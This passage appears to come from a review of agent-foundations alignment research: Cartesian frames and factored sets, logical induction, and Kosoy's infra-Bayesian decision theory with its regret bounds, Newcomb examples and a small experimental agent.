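The 2025 theorem appeared at a machine learning conference, not at ILIAD, but one of its co-authors, Tom Everitt, led the causal incentives track at ILIAD in 2024. The theorem is a companion to a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Together, the two results show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a warning light and a fault in a factory always appear at the same moment. A robot pursuing goals in that factory only has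 to predict that they will appear together. But if someone removes the bulb, the robot needs to know whether the fault causes the light or the light causes the fault.

Causal incentives researchers also use experiments to find out which parts of a system are agents. Google DeepMind (2022) describes a mouse whose movements determine its position, which determines whether it gets cheese. If an experimenter changes how the mouse's movements affect its position, the mouse adapts its choices. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting. From these responses, the experimenter can identify both the decision and the goal without looking inside the mouse.

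Two other ILIAD subjects, computational mechanics and singular learning theory, also concern what learning produces. Computational mechanics groups together all histories that give the same predictions about the future, and shows that an optimal predictor must distinguish between these groups. When the process has hidden states, this amounts to tracking a belief about them. This is close to Nayebi's result about memory, but it involves no goals or actions. Singular learning theory describes which of several solutions a learner will settle on. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ data points, the preferred solution is roughly the one that minimises $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings do almost as well. A cruder solution with low $\lambda$ can therefore be preferred at first, then replaced by a more accurate one as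 data accumulate. This theory could help explain why training would favour a compact planner over a giant table, which selection theorems do not address. But $\lambda$ alone does not show what a network computes, whereas a selection theorem identifies the property that every successful agent must have.

### Drawing the line between agent and world

All these theorems start with an agent already separated from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant stressed that an embedded agent has no such predefined boundary, and Garrabrant has since developed two mathematical tools for describing where the boundary might be.

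A Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) sets out the theory. Here is a frame for someone deciding about an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | Rain, umbrella | Sun, umbrella |
| Never carry it | Rain, no umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
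| Carry it only in rain | Rain, umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
| Carry it only in sun | Rain, no umbrella | Sun, umbrella |

The table alone determines what the agent can control and observe. The agent controls whether there is an umbrella, since one row guarantees it and another rules it out. The agent can observe the rain, because for any two rows there is a third that matches the first in rain and the second in sun. Without the last two rows, the agent could not observe the weather. It follows that no agent can both control and observe the same thing. To observe the umbrella in this sense, the agent would need a row in which it carries the umbrella exactly when it doesn't carry it, which is impossible.

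Frames also let us compare different ways of dividing the same world into agent and environment. In a manager's frame, what the staff do is part of the environment (the columns), while in the frame of the company the manager runs, it is part of the agent (the rows). Fixing what the staff do turns each of the manager's options into an option for the company, and each state of the company's environment into a state of the manager's environment. Such a pair of maps, forward between agents and backward between environments, is called a morphism. It shows that the company can do whatever the manager could do with the staff's behaviour fixed.

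Garrabrant distinguishes frames from boundaries in *Boundaries vs Frames*. A boundary sorts the objects in the world into an inside and an outside, while a frame splits the possible states of the world into two independent parts. Every boundary can be turned into a frame, but the parts of a frame need not correspond to any objects.

Factored sets extend this idea to any number of parts. They describe each possible world by coordinates, called factors, such that every combination of values gives exactly one world. For example, we can describe the two fair bits from the previous section, which agree 90% of the time, by the first bit, $X$, and a factor $V$ that records whether the two differ. The second bit, $Y$, then depends on both factors. $X$ and $V$ have no factor in common, so they are independent whatever the factors' probabilities. $X$ and $Y$ both depend on the factor $X$. They would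 be independent if $V$ were a fair coin, but even a slight bias in $V$ would make them dependent.

In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache, Eisenstat (who developed condensation) and colleagues call the first kind of independence structural. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every distribution in which the factors are independent. They offer their models as an alternative to causal graphs, which work well when the relevant variables are known and at one level of abstraction. Factored spaces can also include variables that are exact functions of others, such as a gas's total energy, which is the sum of its molecules' energies.

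### Demski's papers and the convergence

For some time, Abram Demski was not convinced that these tools captured what makes an agent a separate thing. In a conversation quoted in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski found no existing framework adequate, including Cartesian frames and factored sets. Demski wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary, and saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist.

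A discussion with Garrabrant in spring 2025 changed Demski's view of the tools. *Communication & Trust*, Demski's paper for that summer's ILIAD conference, developed an idea from the discussion, although not in the way Garrabrant had intended. It represents a random variable as a partition, a division of the possible worlds into groups within which the variable has the same value. The umbrella variable, for example, divides the four worlds in the table into two pairs. Demski also distinguished internal from external observations and used ideas from Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of agents. In *Research Reflections*, Demski says the paper "leaves much to be desired" but improves on Demski's paper for the 2024 conference.

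*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, which came out of a research programme under Richard Ngo's mentorship, cites Demski and Critch for the mathematics of dividing the world into an agent, an external world and the interactions between them. It defines an agent's goals as the events that she expects to happen, but only if she acts to make them happen. This is one answer to Wentworth's question about what sort of thing a goal is. The definition seems too broad as it stands, because a driver expects to wear out the tyres and does so only by driving, but worn tyres are not her goal.

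*Research Reflections*, from November 2025, also gives the fullest account of the convergence Demski perceived. For a decade, Demski had watched research partners start on a common project and drift apart as each followed their own taste. In 2025, Garrabrant's frames and factored sets, Critch's boundaries and Eisenstat's condensation suddenly looked to Demski like parts of one calculation. Eisenstat's paper and Demski's both treat random variables as objects in an algebra, and Demski thought Eisenstat's version was better. Rewriting the theory of agents in Eisenstat's version might produce a single framework for deciding when to regard something as an agent and which concepts to describe it with. At ILIAD, the philosopher Steve Petersen also wanted to unite four theories of abstraction, including condensation and natural latents.

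This is one researcher's impression, and Demski warned that colleagues might not share it and that the point of convergence was still murky. A commenter had the same impression and was equally unsure what the common structure might be. People who talk to each other often can feel that their ideas are merging whether or not their theories are mathematically related. The best evidence that the convergence is real came later, when Gillen and Chiang showed how to convert natural latents into condensations and back. No comparable result yet connects either theory to Cartesian frames.

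### Logical uncertainty

An agent smaller than its world also cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory assumes that it can. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. Those axioms determine whether the billionth digit of pi is a 7, so the probability that it is must be 0 or 1, even for someone who has not computed the digit and would sensibly say 10%.

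MIRI researchers including Garrabrant and Critch proposed a solution in 2016, before the first ILIAD conference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it through a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner sets a price for every share each day and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents represents 50% confidence that the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently computable" means that the time the strategy needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

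Suppose a logical inductor prices shares that each pay a dollar if a particular digit of pi is a 7, for ever more distant digits and long before anyone could compute them. If it kept pricing these shares at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make an average profit of 10 cents a share indefinitely. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits. If one could, a trader would exploit the pattern and the prices would have to reflect it.

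Similar arguments yield many of the ordinary rules of probability. If the prices of "this digit is 0", "this digit is 1" and so on up to 9 added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy all ten shares and be sure of a dollar. If prices stayed like this, the reasoner would lose unlimited money, so in the long run the ten beliefs must add up to one.

*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Roughly, it works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders. It then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. The same method handles statements about the prices themselves, such as "today's price of this share is below 50 cents". Traders would buy this share at a low price,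 because the statement would be true, and sell it at a high price, because it would be false, so the price ends up very close to 50 cents.

The guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, since traders can make only finite profits from a finite number of bad days. The algorithm is also much too slow to use.

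A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions. It could price bets on what would happen if an agent took the five-dollar bill, but if the agent never takes it, those bets are called off and no trader profits by correcting the price. A false belief about an action can therefore last indefinitely if it keeps the agent from taking that action.

Demski is now using the theory to work out when one logical inductor should trust another, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress by AI.

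## Learning about a world too large to model: infra-Bayesianism

Unlike logical induction, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda covers actions as well as beliefs. It seeks a theory of agents that learn about the world while pursuing goals in it. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says the aim is to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy compared this to cryptography, where people rely on unproven conjectures that have strong evidence behind them. The agenda starts from AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, and tries to supply what they lack.

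Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel in a small group called CORAL. There seems to be no public record of what Kosoy's announced talk at ILIAD in 2024 covered. The work below appeared elsewhere, mainly at machine learning venues and on the Alignment Forum.

### Why the true hypothesis is out of reach

Realizability fails for an agent smaller than its world, and other learning agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates this with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$ and tries to do well against every strategy in $H$. But a strategy that does this may not belong to $H$, in which case the other player's assumption is false.

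Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and $H$ contains the strategies that choose each move with a fixed probability. Alice counts Bob's moves and adjusts her play, so her strategy isn't in $H$. If Bob does the same, both players' assumptions are false. They could add counting strategies to $H$, but doing well against those may require a strategy outside the larger class. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains its own learners. It remains open, despite some progress with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs able to consult the same device.

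In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) shows how a Bayesian can lose money in such a world. Omega, an agent that is very good at predicting others, has two yes-or-no questions and asks Bob one of them. Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. He may bet on the answer, winning \$1.10 if he is right and losing \$1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his bet can't change the true answer or which question he faces. So whichever question Omega asks, he thinks that yes or no has at least an even chance of being right, and he expects to gain at least 5 cents on average by betting. But Omega predicts his bets and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. He would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

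One commenter doubted that a learner needs to be able to compute the true hypothesis. Suppose an unknown function labels each network with the size of either its largest group of mutually connected points or its largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, yet a learner can tell them apart by checking the label of a fully connected network of $n$ points, which is $n$ in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a class of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could feasibly learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

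### Judging actions by their worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis describe the world only partly. For each action, the hypothesis specifies a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, but not which distribution in the set is the true one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the robot can only narrow down what the people around it might do.

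In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) motivates credal sets with a well-known experiment. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People usually value a \$100 bet on either colour more highly if the ball comes from the first urn. No Bayesian prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black in the second urn must add up to one. But someone who believes only that the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, and who judges bets by their worst case, values each bet on the second urn at \$40 and each bet on the first at \$50. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour raises the value of a bet on the second urn to \$50, because it gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

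Kosoy and Pathak define the value of an action $x$ under a hypothesis $h$ as its lowest expected reward, and the value of the hypothesis as the best such guarantee:

$$V_h = \max_x v_h(x), \qquad v_h(x) = \min\,\{\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)] \;:\; P \in h(x)\,\}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the credal set for $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward if the outcome is $y$, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over outcomes drawn from the distribution $P$. Suppose an agent can choose between two slot machines, or "arms". Arm A pays 0.5 on average, and arm B's average is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The guaranteed averages are 0.5 and 0.3, so an agent following the rule picks A, and $V_h = 0.5$.

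An agent that doesn't know the true hypothesis has to learn it. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the true hypothesis. In the example, the benchmark for 100 rounds is 50. Now add a second hypothesis, under which B pays between 0.6 and 0.9, so that B is the better arm and the benchmark is 60. The learner can start with B. If B's average falls clearly below 0.6, the learner rejects the second hypothesis and switches to A. If B keeps paying 0.7, the learner can stay with it, because 0.7 beats both benchmarks.

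### Updating on evidence

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its plans when it learns something. Consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, Ingrid wins \$1. If not, she is told so and wins \$1 if she correctly guesses whether it is red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black gives her exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, since she loses only if the ball is red. Planning to guess red guarantees her only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls. So she plans to guess black.

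Now she learns that the ball isn't yellow. If she applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in her credal set, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black may be zero, because there may be no black balls. Reasoning from the worst case, she should now guess red.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by keeping the value of the branches that the evidence has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each possibility as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a fixed amount of value. The pair values a payoff function $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. After an observation, it becomes

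$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

$L$ equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and $g$ is the payoff of each history under the agent's plan. The first part removes the histories that the observation rules out. The second part adds to $b$ what those histories contributed to the expected payoff. The agent then rescales the set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has value 1.

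For Ingrid, let $y$ be the proportion of yellow balls, which is between 0 and 2/3. At the start, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. After she learns that the ball isn't yellow, $b = y$, because a yellow ball would have paid \$1. Guessing black is worth $(2/3 - y) + y = 2/3$, and guessing red is worth $1/3 + y$, which is 1/3 at worst, so she sticks to her plan. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, which would have paid her anyway. If she ignored this, such an urn would look worse than it did when she made the plan.

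With a single distribution instead of a set, the update gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers the agent two boxes. One visibly contains \$1,000. The other is closed and contains \$1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice by its effects, recommends taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed. If Omega predicts well, agents who follow this advice usually leave with \$1,000.

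Kosoy told Petillo that this is a special case of realizability failing. Omega simulates the agent, so the agent can't also simulate Omega. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to, because its hypothesis can leave Omega's prediction unspecified. To express that Omega is never wrong, the hypothesis assigns the highest possible reward to any history in which the agent's choice contradicts the prediction, so that such a history is never the worst case.

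| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | \$1,000,000 | Highest possible reward | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Highest possible reward | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops a version in which the probabilities in a hypothesis may add up to less than one, which removes impossible histories from consideration.

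Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, also recommends one box, so this case alone doesn't favour infra-Bayesianism over it. The two theories differ on a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. On tails it asks for \$100, and on heads it pays \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth \$4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, an evidential agent sees only a loss of \$100 and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update still counts what the policy would have earned on heads.

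*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, treats both problems as situations that an agent meets repeatedly and must learn about. Its general theorem requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in situations that never arise. This condition can fail if both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the second only for agents who would leave the \$1,000 after seeing the million. An agent who would take both never sees the million, so it never faces the choice that determines its reward. If Omega sometimes makes mistakes, the agent does face that choice and the difficulty disappears.

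### Regret guarantees

A decision rule is of little use to a learner without a guarantee that the learner can find good actions from experience. Kosoy's 2024 thesis gave the first such guarantee for imprecise bandits, which Kosoy now calls robust bandits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an arm and sees the outcome. The thesis covers hypotheses in which linear equations relate the arms to their credal sets, and proves that regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Average regret per round therefore tends to zero, falling about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

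One of Kosoy's examples is a city that chooses a setting for its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but they choose between the beach and the cinema according to the weather, the films or the lights. Standard bandit methods assume either that each setting has stable average results or that rewards depend on the setting in a regular way. Neither assumption has to hold here, because Kosoy's learner assumes only that the average total number of trips is stable.

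The drawback is a weaker benchmark. If arm B in the earlier example turned out to give a reward of 0.9 every time, a standard measure would compare the learner with 0.9, while Kosoy's would compare it with the guaranteed 0.5. Appel and Kosoy defend this choice for tasks with many steps, where an earlier result shows that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

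Their 2025 paper extends the guarantees from bandits to more general decision problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. It also shows that whether an agent can learn a problem depends on how much regret it must risk on hypotheses that its actions can barely distinguish from its current forecast. If that amount shrinks fast enough as the hypotheses get closer to the forecast, and good forecasts are possible, regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If it shrinks too slowly, no learner can achieve this.

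The forecasts come from a prediction market, much as in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market when the market's odds conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because its bettor would reliably profit and eventually own more than that total.

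A forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. For example, if the hypothesis says that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7 and the arm actually gives 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. The link with logical induction is a shared method of proof, although the bets here are on the outcomes of actions rather than on mathematical statements.

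This algorithm is too slow to be practical. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient one, for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and linear equations determine which average outcomes are possible. The learner keeps a region of combinations of arm and outcome that it treats as possible. The region starts small, so the worst cases inside it look better than they are, and the learner picks the arm whose worst case looks best. If the average outcome stays inside the region, the reward is about as high as expected. If it falls outside, the learner enlarges the region. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the learner can enlarge it only a few times.

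In the first version, the learner played each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, and regret grew as $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from the two researchers' notes, improved this to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with a learner that moves on as soon as the outcomes stray too far. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the change reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do substantially better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is a known lower bound.

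The running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of $T$ and the size of the problem. But small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody expects to be efficiently solvable. This happens in the natural case where the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list. It also happens if the arms form a general many-sided solid, or if the equations become slightly more complex. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

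### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. When it used a single distribution instead of a set, it made exactly the same choices as the Bayesian agent on ordinary two-armed bandits, as the theory predicts.

In a second test, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. The Bayesian agents it beat in the worst case had priors that put all their weight on one extreme combination of chances. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so this comparison mainly shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to worse results.

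The test on Newcomb's problem used prizes of \$1 and \$10 and a predictor that is right with probability $\alpha$. Taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average, and taking both earns $10(1-\alpha) + 1$, so one box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55. The agent switched at that point. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test checked its decision rule but not its ability to learn.

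The last test is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward also sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents did. The table gives results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

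| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, the same as choosing the worse arm 99 times. The agent also handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems without lasting states. Its regret can grow in proportion to $T$, so it lacks the guarantees proved for the theoretical learners.

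### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

Appel and Kosoy reply to this worry that, under their definition of regret, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the two-armed example, if B always yields at least 0.6, the learner must eventually average about 0.6 or more, even though a more pessimistic hypothesis is also true. The agent is cautious only about what it has no hypothesis about.

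This answers the objection for worlds in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. The difficulty remains in cases like the test with the harmful arm, where an agent can't find out that an arm is safe without risking a catastrophe. Kosoy intends another part of the agenda, on agents that reason about their own thinking, to solve such traps, among other problems.

### Physicalist superimitation

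Kosoy's candidate alignment method is physicalist superimitation, formerly called PreDCA. An AI system would use its model of the physical world to work out who its users are and what they want, then pursue those goals more capably than the users can. To do this, it must be able to tell which computations, including people's minds, the world is running. Kosoy and Appel propose a way to do so in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their hypotheses cover both physical states and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical universe runs. Roughly, a program counts as running when the physical world would be different if its output were different. The agent can then look for itself and others among the running programs.

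The theory implies the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not take place. But people seem to have such preferences, for instance that suffering not occur. Kosoy later called this the main objection to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* and said that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

### The distance from language models

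None of these results applies directly to today's language models. The efficient algorithm covers one narrow class of bandits, and the working agent chooses between two arms or two boxes. Kosoy told Petillo that the theory might still matter in three ways. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, use it to design new kinds of AI, or study simple algorithms that they can prove safe and build practical systems by analogy with them. CORAL is working towards the first by trying to explain how learners exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, which may be why neural networks generalise so well.

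Kosoy also argued that experiments on current systems can't replace theory, because trends may not hold when systems become more capable or developers switch to different algorithms. That is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that this one will be ready in time. In the interview, which dates from May 2024 or earlier, Kosoy expected that AI would not threaten human survival for several decades. An AI model supplied the improvement in the main theorem of the 2026 bandit paper, which gives some reason to think that progress is speeding up in both the theory and AI capabilities.
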